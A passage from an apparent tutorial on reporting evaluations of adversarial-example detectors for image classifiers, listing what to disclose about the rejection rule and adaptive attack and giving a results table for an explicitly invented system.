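- **The exact rejection rule and its false positive rate.** The evaluator should measure this rate on clean images that played no part in training the network or setting the threshold, and should say what the system does with rejected inputs.
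- **The adaptive attack.** This includes its loss, the weight on the output constraint, the number of steps and restarts, and what the attacker knows. Results for less informed attackers belong in a separate column.

For the invented system with 100 images, the main results might look like this.

| Budget | Robust accuracy of the classifier alone | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 86% |
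| 2/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 62% |
| 16/255 | 5% | 25% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 0% |

The detector lowers accuracy by four percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by 32 points at 8/255. By Tramèr's theorem, the 62% at 8/255 should be compared with the best robust accuracy of other classifiers at 4/255. If the operator switches the detector off because it rejects too many customers' photographs, the middle column applies.
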